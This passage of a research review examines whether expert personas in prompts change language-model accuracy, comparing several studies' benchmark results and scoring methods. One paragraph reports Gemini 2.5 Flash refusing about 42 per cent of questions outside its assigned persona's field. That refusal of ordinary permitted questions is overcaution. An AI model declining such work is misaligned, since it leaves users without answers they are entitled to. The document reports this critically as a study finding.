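A model that samples its answers can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next, so a difference between prompts in a single run may be due to chance. Basil and colleagues, a group at the Wharton School, therefore asked every question 25 times under each prompt. For each combination of prompt and model, they collected 4,950 answers to the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 7,500 answers to 300 questions from the engineering, law and chemistry sections of MMLU-Pro.

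The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. The twelve prompts were a baseline, eight world-class expert personas in fields from physics to history, and three personas with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up" and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline for any model. The only significant gain came from the young-child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 points. Nobody has a theory of why this persona would help with doctoral-level chemistry, and Basil and colleagues treat the gain as a quirk of the model. It is also a reason to be cautious about single significant results among many comparisons, including those that favour expert personas.

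On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and the researchers counted nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved under all five expert personas. The engineering persona produced a substantial gain of 8.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 14.8. However, the model answered questions on engineering, law and chemistry under each persona, so specialist knowledge probably does not explain the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next model in the same family, showed no such benefit.

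Matching the expert's field to the question did not reliably help either. On GPQA Diamond, Basil and colleagues tested personas of experts in the question's own field, a neighbouring field and an unrelated field (for a physics question, these were physics, mathematics and economics). None of the three did significantly better than the baseline.

Personas lowered scores more readily than they raised them. On GPQA Diamond, all three low-knowledge personas made o4-mini less accurate, and the toddler persona also made GPT-4o less accurate. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and layperson personas hurt Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that expert personas had helped. The weighted average in the previous section predicts this asymmetry, because a weight on specialists that is already high can fall much further than it can rise.

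Mismatched experts caused a different kind of failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing an expert from outside the question's field, often declined to answer, citing a lack of expertise. It refused in an average of 10.56 of the 25 tries per question, or 42 per cent. If a model would otherwise get 80 per cent of its answers right, refusals at that rate would cut its score to about 46 per cent, with no loss of knowledge. In a sense the model is following the prompt well, since an economist might reasonably pass on a question about organic synthesis. But the refusals are a serious problem for a company that puts one fixed expert in the system prompt and then receives questions on everything. They would not show up under log-likelihood scoring, which never lets the model refuse.

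OpenAI trained o3-mini and o4-mini to reason without being told to, and neither improved reliably when given an expert persona. This fits the explanation that earlier gains from role-play came mainly from getting models to reason.

Asking each question 25 times gives a good estimate for that question, but the study has only 198 or 300 questions, so its results are less precise than the repetition might suggest. The published intervals extend about 6 points either side of the estimate, so the study could easily miss an effect of 3 or 4 points in either direction.

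### Whole professions in the system prompt

One objection to this view is that "You are a world-class physicist" contains no physics. A longer prompt could include what a physicist knows, such as standard methods, common mistakes and checks to run before trusting a result. Kassis (2026) tested such prompts in *Scientific Agents* on a recent model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The prompts come from an open collection of 503 profiles, each written as an operating manual for one scientific or engineering profession. The median length is 2,549 words. Profiles open with a sentence such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician", then cover how to frame a problem, which tools and databases to use, how to troubleshoot, and when the work counts as finished. Kassis is affiliated with K-Dense, the company that made the collection, and so had no obvious motive to report unfavorable results.

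The experiment had five conditions. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The other four were a full expert profile matched to the question, the opening sentence of that profile, a full profile from an unrelated profession, and a general guide to scientific rigour with no reference to a particular field. For a hydraulics question, the matched profile was of a hydraulic engineer and the unrelated one was of an ophthalmologist. There were 100 matched profiles in all. Gemini answered 4,488 questions from nine tests under every condition, and the answers were marked using fixed rules. The table gives the percentage correct.

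| Test | Baseline | One-sentence role | General guide | Unrelated profile | Matched profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 71.4 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science, multiple choice) | 42.1 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 42.9 | 41.3 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 66.8 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 92.2 |
| SciKnowEval (four sciences) | 86.1 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
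| ClimaQA (climate science) | 82.4 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| Laboratory protocols: missing details | 76.0 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| Laboratory protocols: finding errors | 70.2 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 68.9 |
| Laboratory protocols: ordering steps | 66.3 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Average | 72.7 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 72.1 |

On average, the matched profile scored 0.6 points below the baseline (95 per cent interval −1.5 to +0.2), and an unrelated profile did just as well as the matched one. The one-sentence role, the closest of these prompts to an ordinary expert persona, scored within 0.2 points of the baseline. The matched profile's largest loss was 2.2 points, on medicine. The interval for that loss excludes zero, but none of the 36 such comparisons Kassis made between prompts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

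In repeated runs on part of SuperGPQA, the profile raised Gemini's median hidden reasoning from about 600 tokens to about 1,300. If a persona helps by making a model think for longer, this should have been a favourable case, but the extra reasoning produced no measurable benefit. Across the tests, matched profiles raised the cost of a successful answer to between 2.2 and 4.5 times the baseline, partly because answers were longer and partly because every call has to include the profile. The unrelated profile and the general guide cost about as much as the matched profiles, while the one-sentence role stayed close to the baseline.

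On the first attempt at SuperGPQA, technical errors at the provider stopped 27.9 per cent of the baseline calls but only 1.2 per cent of the calls with a profile. With failed calls marked as wrong, the profile scored 71.6 per cent and the baseline 54.0. But the general guide scored 72.2 and the unrelated profile 71.9 by the same count, so the advantage did not come from expertise. Without those two controls and the retries, the experiment would have seemed to show that a persona adds 17.6 points. Kassis does not know why longer prompts failed less often.

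Kassis also tested the bioinformatician profile on harder work. In 60 problems from the BioMysteryBench test, the model has to analyse anonymous biological data with software tools over many steps. A run scored zero if it used more than 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes. Averaged over three runs, the model solved 56.7 per cent of the problems with the baseline prompt and 46.7 per cent with the profile. The interval for this 10-point loss runs from −16.7 to −3.3.

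Most of the loss seems to come from the token and time limits. Of 180 attempts in each condition, 88 ran out of tokens or time with the profile, compared with 61 without it. Among attempts that finished in the first run, the solve rates were almost equal, at 87.9 and 87.8 per cent. That comparison is not quite fair, because the prompt affects which problems the model finishes, but the token counts also suggest that the limits matter. The system resends the prompt at every step, and the model took about 21 steps per problem, so a profile of median length, about 4,800 tokens, would add roughly 100,000 tokens. The actual difference in average use in the first run was about 88,000. A larger budget might remove much of the 10-point loss, but the profile would still make each attempt more expensive.

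Three runs are few for a result this size, and the differences varied (−11.7, −18.3 and 0). Some runs may also have inherited software installed by earlier ones. Kassis tested only one model, at a low reasoning setting. The scores cover only final answers, so the profiles could improve the design of an experiment or the clarity of a report without changing the scores.

### How an average near zero can hide large effects

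Basil and colleagues qualify their own result. Personas changed overall accuracy very little, but they could greatly raise or lower accuracy on individual questions. An invented example with four questions, each asked 25 times per condition, shows how both can be true.

| Question | Correct without persona | Correct with persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 | +15 |
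| 3 | 21 of 25 | 6 of 25 | −15 |
| 4 | 10 of 25 | 11 of 25 | +1 |
| All | 60 of 100 | 61 of 100 | +1 |

Overall accuracy rises from 60 to 61 per cent, so it is right to report no effect on average. But the persona helps on question 2 and hurts on question 3, and a change from 5 correct answers to 20 is far too large to be luck. Basil and colleagues therefore still recommend trying several prompts for recurring tasks. A firm that classifies the same kind of invoice every day can test whether a persona helps or hurts with that work.

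Most users can't do this, because they ask a question once and don't know the answer. They would need to predict which questions a persona will help with, and Zheng and colleagues could do that barely better than chance.

Some changes in individual answers can also be ordinary variation between runs. On SuperGPQA, the model with Kassis's matched profile corrected 43 answers that it had got wrong with the baseline prompt and spoiled 34 that it had got right. The net gain of 9 out of 1,193 questions is the 0.8 points in the table. The 77 changed results make up 6.5 per cent of the questions, which is no more than Kassis found by repeating the baseline prompt. In three baseline runs on a sample of 280 questions, any two runs differed in whether the answer was right on an average of 7.4 per cent of questions.

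A near-zero average can mean that personas have real effects that cancel out, or that they have no effect. A single run per question cannot distinguish between the two. Repeated tries showed real effects that cancel out in Basil and colleagues' data, but there may be no such effects in Kassis's SuperGPQA results.

### Against the claim of consistent damage

These studies cast doubt on the advice to use expert personas to get more accurate answers. They also cast doubt on the claim that expert personas consistently reduce accuracy, which many readers will take from the title of Hu and colleagues' paper and the MMLU losses it reports.

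The clearest conflict is with Luz de Araujo and colleagues, because the two groups tested some of the same models. With a fixed expert persona, Qwen2.5-7B did significantly better on 5 of the 27 tasks, significantly worse on 2 and about the same on the other 20. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 5, 3 and 19. If personas regularly interfered with these models' recall of facts, the losses should outnumber the gains, especially since more than half of the tasks came from MMLU-Pro.

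Kassis's results conflict with a loss as large as the 3.6 points that Hu and colleagues found with their shortest personas. That loss lies well outside the interval for the full profiles, and the one-sentence role did even less harm than the profiles. But Gemini 3.8 Flash reasons before it answers and is far more capable than a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a persona may harm small models without harming large recent ones.

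The other two studies provide weaker evidence against damage. Basil and colleagues found a clear counterexample in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored higher on MMLU-Pro with every expert persona. They also found nine significant losses on that test, though some of these may have come from the toddler and layperson personas, and their margins of error were wide enough that they would often miss a true loss of 3.6 points. Zheng and colleagues found that no role was significantly better than having no role, which is equally consistent with slight harm and no effect. Their method was also closer to Hu and colleagues' method, since they used MMLU and did not let the models write out their reasoning.

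Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy under an expert persona in one set of experiments but were mostly unaffected in another. Hu and colleagues scored MMLU by log-likelihood, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues graded written answers to other tests.

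## The view that the effect depends on the type of task

In March 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed that the favourable and unfavourable reports are both right because they cover different kinds of task. They argue that an expert persona improves tasks that depend on alignment, such as writing, role-play and refusing harmful requests, but harms tasks that depend on pretraining, such as MMLU, mathematics and coding. Both effects grow with the amount of instruction tuning a model has had. If Hu and colleagues are right, users could tell from the task alone when to leave the persona out.

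### Six models and twelve personas

The researchers tested six open models released between late 2023 and January 2025. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are ordinary instruction-tuned models. Mixtral-8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs each token through only some of its sub-networks, called experts, which are unrelated to expert personas. The other two are DeepSeek's reasoning-distilled versions of a Llama and a Qwen model.

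Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the twelve personas, modeling them on Xu and colleagues' generated descriptions. Eight match the categories of MT-Bench: writing, role-play, reasoning, mathematics, coding, extracting information from a text, STEM and the humanities. The other four are a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a "compliant" assistant that carries out requests without adding warnings. Each persona comes in versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens.

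The list has no social scientist or doctor, so Hu and colleagues used the helpful assistant as the matched persona for MMLU's social sciences and "other" subjects. The shortest version of that persona is "You are a helpful assistant", which Kassis used as a baseline with no expert persona. In Hu and colleagues' main table, Qwen2.5-7B's entire loss on MMLU comes from these two areas. In STEM and the humanities, where the prompt gave the model a specialist persona, it scored exactly the same as it did without one.

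For each MMLU question, the researchers put the persona first, then five worked examples, then the question, and they used log-likelihood scoring. They tested refusals with 400 requests from HarmBench, 79 from JailbreakBench and several hundred from PKU-SafeRLHF, which collects potentially unsafe requests from real conversations.

### Gains and losses in the same model

The paper's headline figures match those it gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 with the shortest personas and 66.3 with the longest. Over the test's 14,042 questions, that is about 500 more wrong answers with the shortest personas and about 740 more with the longest.

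On MT-Bench, matched personas raised the grade in five of the eight categories (writing, role-play, reasoning, extraction and STEM) and lowered it in mathematics, coding and the humanities. The changes in the main table range from a gain of 0.60 in STEM to a loss of 0.85 in the humanities, and almost cancel out. On JailbreakBench, the safety monitor raised the refusal rate from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent, a difference of 14 refusals.

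Results from Llama-3.1-8B best illustrate the argument because they compare two types of task in the same subject. With the matched persona, the model's grade for open-ended STEM answers on MT-Bench rose from 8.28 to 8.75, while its accuracy on MMLU's STEM questions fell from 58.9 to 45.1 per cent. Researchers who ran only one of these benchmarks would therefore recommend or warn against the persona for science depending on which they chose.

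Qwen2.5-7B's largest loss was in humanities, which is harder to explain. MT-Bench humanities questions ask for essays and arguments, and a judge grades the answers partly on depth and clarity, so outside writing and role-play, this category should be the most likely to benefit from a scholarly persona. With ten questions per category, both the loss and several of the gains could be noise.

### The proposed mechanism

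Hu and colleagues' explanation has four steps:

1. Instruction tuning teaches the model to treat some text, especially the system prompt, as directions about what it is and how it should behave.
2. An expert persona is a direction of this kind, so it strengthens the behaviour that instruction tuning taught. Role, tone and layout gain influence over each next token.
3. If graders reward that behaviour, the score rises.
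4. If the score depends on recalling a fact, the same influence interferes, and the fact has less say in which token comes next.

A rough formula, which is not in the paper, shows what follows from these steps:

Effect of the persona = s × (b − r)

Here b is the share of the score that comes from trained behaviour, r is the share that comes from recall, and s is how strongly the persona affects the model. A polite email might have b = 0.9 and r = 0.1, which makes the effect +0.8s. A biology question with four options might have b = 0.1 and r = 0.9, which makes it −0.8s. The task determines the sign of the effect, and everything else changes only its size.

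A longer persona should increase s, and so help more with the email and do more harm on the biology question. Heavier training to obey system prompts should also increase s, so the models that gain most in refusals should lose most on MMLU. According to the formula, if a five-token persona helps with a task, a 150-token version should not hurt performance on the same task.

All of this is a hypothesis, because Hu and colleagues measured scores, not the process inside the model that produces them. A persona could produce the same scores without affecting recall, just by lowering the probability of the answer letters, as in the recombinant-DNA example.

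A model that normally states that the Earth orbits the Sun will deny it when playing Aristotle. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether the model's internal representation of the fact changes too. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell 800 true statements from 800 false ones using only the model's internal activations. They then had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical characters and applied probes to false statements that the characters would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a "luminiferous aether" carries light.

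A system prompt alone made Llama adopt the character's identity in every test answer, but changed its representation of truth only slightly. Even training the model on 300 in-character answers shifted the scores of falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Role-play did have some effect, since falsehoods the character would have rejected scored lower than those the character would have accepted.

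These results make it unlikely that a persona erases facts. They are compatible with interference between the stored fact and the answer, which is all that step 4 requires, but they don't confirm it. Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model complete statements to read, whereas a model answering an exam question has to find the fact itself. Also, giving a model an expert persona doesn't require it to believe anything false.

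### Length, strength of training and placement

Longer personas lowered MMLU scores more, as predicted, but not in proportion to their length. The first five tokens lowered the score by 3.6 points, and the next 145 or so lowered it by only another 1.7. It looks as if most of the effect came from having any persona at all.

With Hu and colleagues' scoring method, the model also can't use the extra advice in the longer personas, such as an instruction to double-check arithmetic, because it writes no working. The extra drop in performance with long personas might therefore be smaller if the model could write out an answer.

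The evidence on strength of training is mixed. Among the three ordinary instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B lost the most on MMLU and gained the most in refusals of harmful requests, and Mistral-7B changed least on both, as predicted. But Mistral-7B already refused most of the harmful requests, so it had little room to improve. With matched personas, its MT-Bench grades also fell in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, where personas are supposed to help. The three models also differ in developer, training data and default system prompt, so their order could have many causes.

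Hu and colleagues also varied whether the persona appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. If the mechanism depends on training to obey system prompts, the same persona should have a larger effect there than in the user's message. They link the size of the effect to instruction tuning but draw no separate conclusion about placement.

Comparing the two placements is complicated because a persona in the system prompt also replaces the model's default persona, which a persona in the user's message leaves in place. Losing the default could account for 4.4 points of the apparent damage to Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score, but only 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, too little to explain its drop. Personas in the user's message can also have a large effect. Ji and colleagues found that role phrases in the user's request, such as "as a data scientist", reduced how well models obeyed constraints by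 17 to 30 points.

### What the random personas add

The paper's "random" condition is the average over all twelve personas, including the matched one. On MMLU, choosing a suitable expert made no consistent difference. The matched personas beat the average in two of the five models compared, lost to it in two and tied in one (Mixtral was not included). Matching also didn't help much with the open-ended answers in MT-Bench, where the average persona got a better overall grade than the matched personas with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and a slightly worse one with Llama-3.1-8B. If an essay improves about as much when the model plays a mathematician as when it plays a writer, the improvement has little to do with expertise.

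Refusals were different. For Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate averaged over the three tests was 60.3 per cent with no persona, 67.3 with the safety monitor and 59.4 across all twelve personas. The eleven personas other than the safety monitor averaged about 58.7 per cent, slightly below the rate with no persona. In the other two instruction-tuned models, the average persona changed the refusal rate by less than half a point.

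This fits poorly with step 2 of the mechanism. Instruction tuning taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so if personas generally strengthened behaviour learned that way, a mathematician or critic persona should also make it refuse more often. The "compliant" persona probably pulls the average down, but it is only one of the eleven. A simpler explanation is that the model does what the prompt describes. The longer versions of the safety monitor persona include instructions to evaluate requests for risk and hold firm boundaries against harmful content, and the model then refuses more requests. Those instructions might work as well without the job title.

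### Models trained to reason

The two reasoning-distilled models gave a different pattern. Almost any persona helped them with reasoning, coding and STEM, as these MT-Bench grades show.

| Model and category | No persona | Average of twelve personas | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Llama, reasoning | 5.35 | 6.24 | 6.35 |
| DeepSeek's Llama, coding | 5.70 | 6.13 | 6.30 |
| DeepSeek's Llama, STEM | 5.80 | 6.51 | 6.20 |
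| DeepSeek's Qwen, reasoning | 5.75 | 6.28 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen, coding | 5.10 | 6.33 | 6.55 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen, STEM | 6.33 | 6.41 | 6.40 |

The margins of error are wide (more than a full point for the coding grades without a persona), but all twelve differences from the baseline are positive. Most of the gain again appears with the average persona, so that part of the gain does not depend on matching the expert to the question.

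Refusal rates stayed between 0 and 0.5 per cent with every prompt. If DeepSeek's further training erased the earlier safety training, as Hu and colleagues suppose, the safety monitor persona had no trained refusals to strengthen. That further training was also heavy in reasoning, code and STEM, the three areas where personas helped, so one could generalise the hypothesis and suppose that a persona strengthens whatever the later training taught.

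That version explains this table well, but it makes the categories less useful. Coding would depend on pretraining in Qwen2.5-7B, where the matched persona lowered the grade, and on later training in DeepSeek's Qwen model, where the persona raised it. A user would need to know how the developer trained the model before they could use the task to predict a persona's effect.

The results for these two models also contradict the claim about strength of training. DeepSeek's Qwen model lost about 18 points on MMLU with matched personas, while Qwen2.5-7B lost fewer than 3. If the claim were right, a persona should barely affect the two models' recall, because models that don't follow an explicit instruction to guard against harm seem unlikely to be very sensitive to their system prompts.

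### Sorting the earlier reports

The hypothesis is appealing because it could settle an old argument without discarding any data. Most favourable reports relied on judges' opinions of open-ended answers, and most unfavourable ones relied on answer keys. The table compares the hypothesis's predictions with results from earlier sections.

| Study | What earned marks | Effect of an expert persona | Fit with the hypothesis |
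|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | An LLM judge's preference | Preferred about two to one | Good |
| Do and colleagues, single expert | Correct multiple-choice answer | Worse in 18 of 20 comparisons | Good |
| Basil and colleagues | Correct letter, over 25 tries | No reliable change in most models | Partial |
| Zheng and colleagues, revised study | Correct option number | No role significantly better than none | Partial |
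| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Correct written answer | No significant change on most tasks | Poor |
| Kong and colleagues | Correct answer to a reasoning problem | Better on 10 of 12 tests | Poor |

Salewski and colleagues' results look like evidence for personas but also fit, since they show only that matched experts beat mismatched ones.

The hypothesis also explains some of the null results. On an average that gives equal weight to eight MT-Bench categories, four areas of MMLU and three refusal tests, matched personas moved Qwen2.5-7B's score from 71.8 to 72.2, because gains in refusals offset losses in knowledge. The same average fell by about 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.5 for Mistral-7B, so the gains and losses don't always balance.

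This doesn't explain the null results in the table, which come from tests with answer keys. The hypothesis predicts lower scores on such tests, so finding no change supports it only weakly. Hu and colleagues could reply that the other studies let models write out their answers or used larger models, but then the outcome depends on something other than the type of task.

Among the older results, Kong and colleagues' gains conflict most clearly with this view, because they include gains in mathematics, which Hu and colleagues class as pretraining-dependent. A defender could say that the 2023 ChatGPT often skipped its working, and that the role prompt strengthened a trained tendency to write out steps. This explanation fits the test of joining last letters. It fits school arithmetic less well, because the model already wrote out its steps there and the role still added 8.5 points. The explanation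 also weakens the hypothesis, because if mathematics can count as alignment-dependent whenever a persona helps with it, the hypothesis no longer predicts whether a persona will raise or lower the score.

### Results from newer models

Studies of newer models provide evidence against both halves of the hypothesis. If the half about trained behaviour is right, a persona should make models better at following instructions. Ji and colleagues tested this almost directly on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all eight followed instructions less well with a persona. In one example, the user asks for a short hospital guideline on heart failure with no commas and a title in a set format. The model met both conditions without a persona but failed when told to be a cardiologist.

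A computer program checked the constraints, so a judge's taste cannot explain the decline. The odds of meeting every constraint were about one-eighth as high with the persona, and adjusting for answer length barely changed that figure, so longer answers do not explain the decline either. Compliance fell most for constraints on the answer's content and less for those on its outer structure.

Step 2 can be kept if it is modified. A persona is itself an instruction, and a model that follows it more closely may follow other instructions less closely. For example, a model given a cardiologist persona may use commas when the prompt forbids them, because a cardiologist writing a guideline would use them. This would explain both the expert depth and the broken constraints. In this version, however, the persona competes with other instructions rather than strengthening trained behaviour in general,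 and keeping to a requested format is among the first things to suffer.

In one example from the same study, a persona seems to bring out more knowledge. The user asks for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, using Python. Without a persona, the model describes a generic prediction pipeline. When the words "as a data scientist" are added, it warns that aggressive fluid treatment, which is standard for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury because of swelling. The judge's score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. This is a single example, picked to illustrate a gain, but the warning is a medical fact that the model must have learned, and the persona did not stop the model from stating it.

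Xiao and colleagues found that task type matters, but they divided tasks differently from Hu and colleagues. All their questions were open-ended and an LLM judge graded every answer, so Hu and colleagues' method would class most of them as tasks where personas help. On questions asking for advice, a plain "you are an expert" prompt barely changed the average grade (4.376 without it, 4.387 with it). On questions asking for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, it lowered the average grade from 4.435 to 4.330. Across all the questions, accuracy grades were practically identical with and without the prompt, while clarity grades fell. Clarity is a matter of style, which personas should improve under Hu and colleagues' hypothesis.

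Evidence from longer prompts is a problem for this view's claim about recall. Kassis gave Gemini 3.8 Flash expert profiles that were typically about 30 times as long as Hu and colleagues' longest personas. On average, the model's accuracy was only 0.5 points lower with the full profiles than with their opening sentences alone. If interference with recall grew steadily with the amount of text about an expert, profiles this long should have lowered accuracy noticeably. However, Gemini could reason before answering, which may have helped it recover from any interference.

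Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, provide a closer comparison because they used MMLU itself and, by their formula, took the model's most probable option as its answer. They also used MMLU-Redux, a version of the test with its errors corrected. Expert role prompts in English changed accuracy on MMLU as follows:

| Model | No persona | Expert persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 75.4 |
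| Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 58.9 |

The largest model gained 1.5 points on a knowledge-retrieval test and 1.8 on MMLU-Redux. The only loss in the table is 0.2 points, although Llama3-8B also lost 1.5 on MMLU-Redux. Zhuang and colleagues argue that a role helps when the model represents the expert and the field accurately, which larger models are more likely to do. If so, the same persona on the same test can help one model and hurt another, which contradicts the task-type hypothesis. Their evidence comes mainly from the four Qwen3 models, and a gain of 1.5 points in the largest model of one family is weak support for a general rule.

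Zhuang and colleagues also varied how detailed the persona was. For Qwen3-4B, they tried richer descriptions, written by GPT-5.5, in seven subjects where a simple role prompt had lowered accuracy. The average loss shrank from 5.6 per cent with the simple persona to 1.9 with a moderate one and 0.7 with a rich one. Hu and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that the loss should grow as personas get longer. But Zhuang and colleagues chose these subjects because the simple persona had done badly in them, and some of those results must have been due to chance. Almost any new wording would look better, so the improvement is weak evidence that longer personas help, though it is stronger evidence that they don't increase the loss.

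The two studies disagree most about Llama. Hu and colleagues found that matched personas lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by about 22 points, while Zhuang and colleagues found that they raised the score of the closely related Llama3-8B by 0.7. But when Zhuang and colleagues wrote the persona in Khmer and kept the questions in English, Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 61.1 to 33.3 per cent. The claimed expertise was the same in both languages, so the claim itself cannot explain a drop of that size.

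## Whether lower MMLU scores mean lost knowledge

Hu and colleagues interpret a lower MMLU score as impaired recall. But the score could also fall with recall intact, if the persona changes only how the model expresses its answer or how the scoring method extracts it. If recall is impaired, a chatbot told to be a cardiologist will give patients more wrong facts, but the loss may disappear if only the expression changes and the model can answer in full sentences, as chatbots normally do.

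Studies that grade written answers find that personas have almost no effect on average. This favours the view that the lower MMLU scores reflect a change in how the model expresses its knowledge rather than lost knowledge, but those studies also used different tests and personas. The MMLU losses therefore need to be examined separately, starting with how the answers were scored.

### What the letter probabilities measure

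Hu and colleagues gave the model a persona and five worked examples, then scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters instead of having it write an answer. They say they chose this log-likelihood scoring because it measures the model's "internal knowledge distribution" rather than its ability to follow a format.

The worry about format is reasonable. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that when Llama-2-7B had to write its answers, it refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. Grading the written answers therefore gave it a failing score on that subject, regardless of what it knew. Scoring the model on the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters avoids this problem because refusal is not one of the options.

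They have a problem of their own, though, which is easiest to see by splitting the probability of a letter in two:

P(letter) = P(reply starts with a letter) × P(this letter | reply starts with a letter)

The first factor is the same for all four letters, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable. A persona that only makes a model chattier, shifting probability from the letters to words like "The", doesn't change the score. The score falls only if the letters' ranking by probability changes, as in the invented example of the recombinant-DNA question.

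A model's MMLU score could fall in a few ways without any loss of knowledge. If the model is about to start its reply with a sentence instead of a letter, the probabilities left for the four letters may be a poor guide to the answer it would reach, and small biases can decide their order. The model may favor the first option, or a letter it has just seen in an example. "A" is also an English word, so its probability can include replies that begin "A bacterium can..." and don't choose option A.

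Wang and colleagues measured how often the most probable letter differed from the answer the model went on to write. They then extended the work in Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Look at the Text* (this is a different Hu). In both papers, a trained classifier read the written answers, and the prompt asked for a single letter. The MMLU results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Letter and text disagree | Score by letter probability | Score by written answer |
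|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the first token was the wrong place to look for a letter. A correction for guessing shows how misleading the result would be as a measure of knowledge. If a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its score is K + (1 − K)/4, which gives

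K = (score − 25) / 75

with the score in per cent. By letter probability, Gemma knows about 7 per cent of the answers. By its own writing, it knows 34 per cent. No persona was involved, and the gap of 20.6 points is larger than most of the losses that Hu and colleagues attribute to personas.

For Llama-2-7B, the letter scores also depended more on the order of the options than the written answers did. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options and measured the entropy of the model's choices, which is zero if it always picks the same content and two if it picks all four equally often. The entropy was 1.04 by letter probability and 0.68 by written answer. For Mistral, it was 0.52 by both measures.

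These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and they were given no worked examples. Hu and colleagues' five examples should have taught their models to answer with a letter, which would shrink the mismatch. But examples can also distort the letter probabilities. On opinion questions, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B a template that ended in "Answer: C", and C then had the highest probability about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the model was simply told to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

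*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) offers a simple partial remedy, which is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and read the letter probabilities after it. This reduced the mismatch and raised accuracy across several models and tests. It works because the phrase takes the place of any opening sentence the model might have written before the letter.

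So log-likelihood scoring can make a model appear to lack knowledge it has, but it doesn't always. The mismatch was small for Mistral and Mixtral, and letter probabilities and written labels agree in some clinical models. Zhuang and colleagues also scored MMLU by the most probable option, and English-language expert personas barely lowered their models' scores. Whether the scoring misled Hu and colleagues depends on their particular runs.

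### The scores model by model

The table gives Hu and colleagues' MMLU scores in per cent. "Average" is the mean over all twelve personas. Asterisks mark the two areas where the "matched" persona was the helpful assistant.

| Model | Persona | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences* | Other* | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 68.3 | 63.6 | 82.7 | 76.4 | 71.7 |
| | Matched | 68.3 | 63.6 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 69.0 |
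| | Average | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 58.9 | 65.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 | 68.4 |
| | Matched | 45.1 | 50.6 | 21.8 | 68.0 | 46.3 |
| | Average | 36.5 | 48.1 | 57.6 | 54.7 | 49.1 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 50.9 | 54.6 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 59.8 |
| | Matched | 48.4 | 54.4 | 66.3 | 66.4 | 58.4 |
| | Average | 48.0 | 54.1 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek's Llama | None | 46.9 | 47.7 | 60.6 | 60.2 | 53.1 |
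| | Matched | 44.5 | 45.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 50.5 |
| | Average | 43.9 | 44.7 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen | None | 55.7 | 44.1 | 61.2 | 53.8 | 52.6 |
| | Matched | 36.0 | 30.9 | 40.5 | 28.1 | 34.4 |
| | Average | 35.8 | 29.6 | 41.0 | 36.9 | 35.1 |

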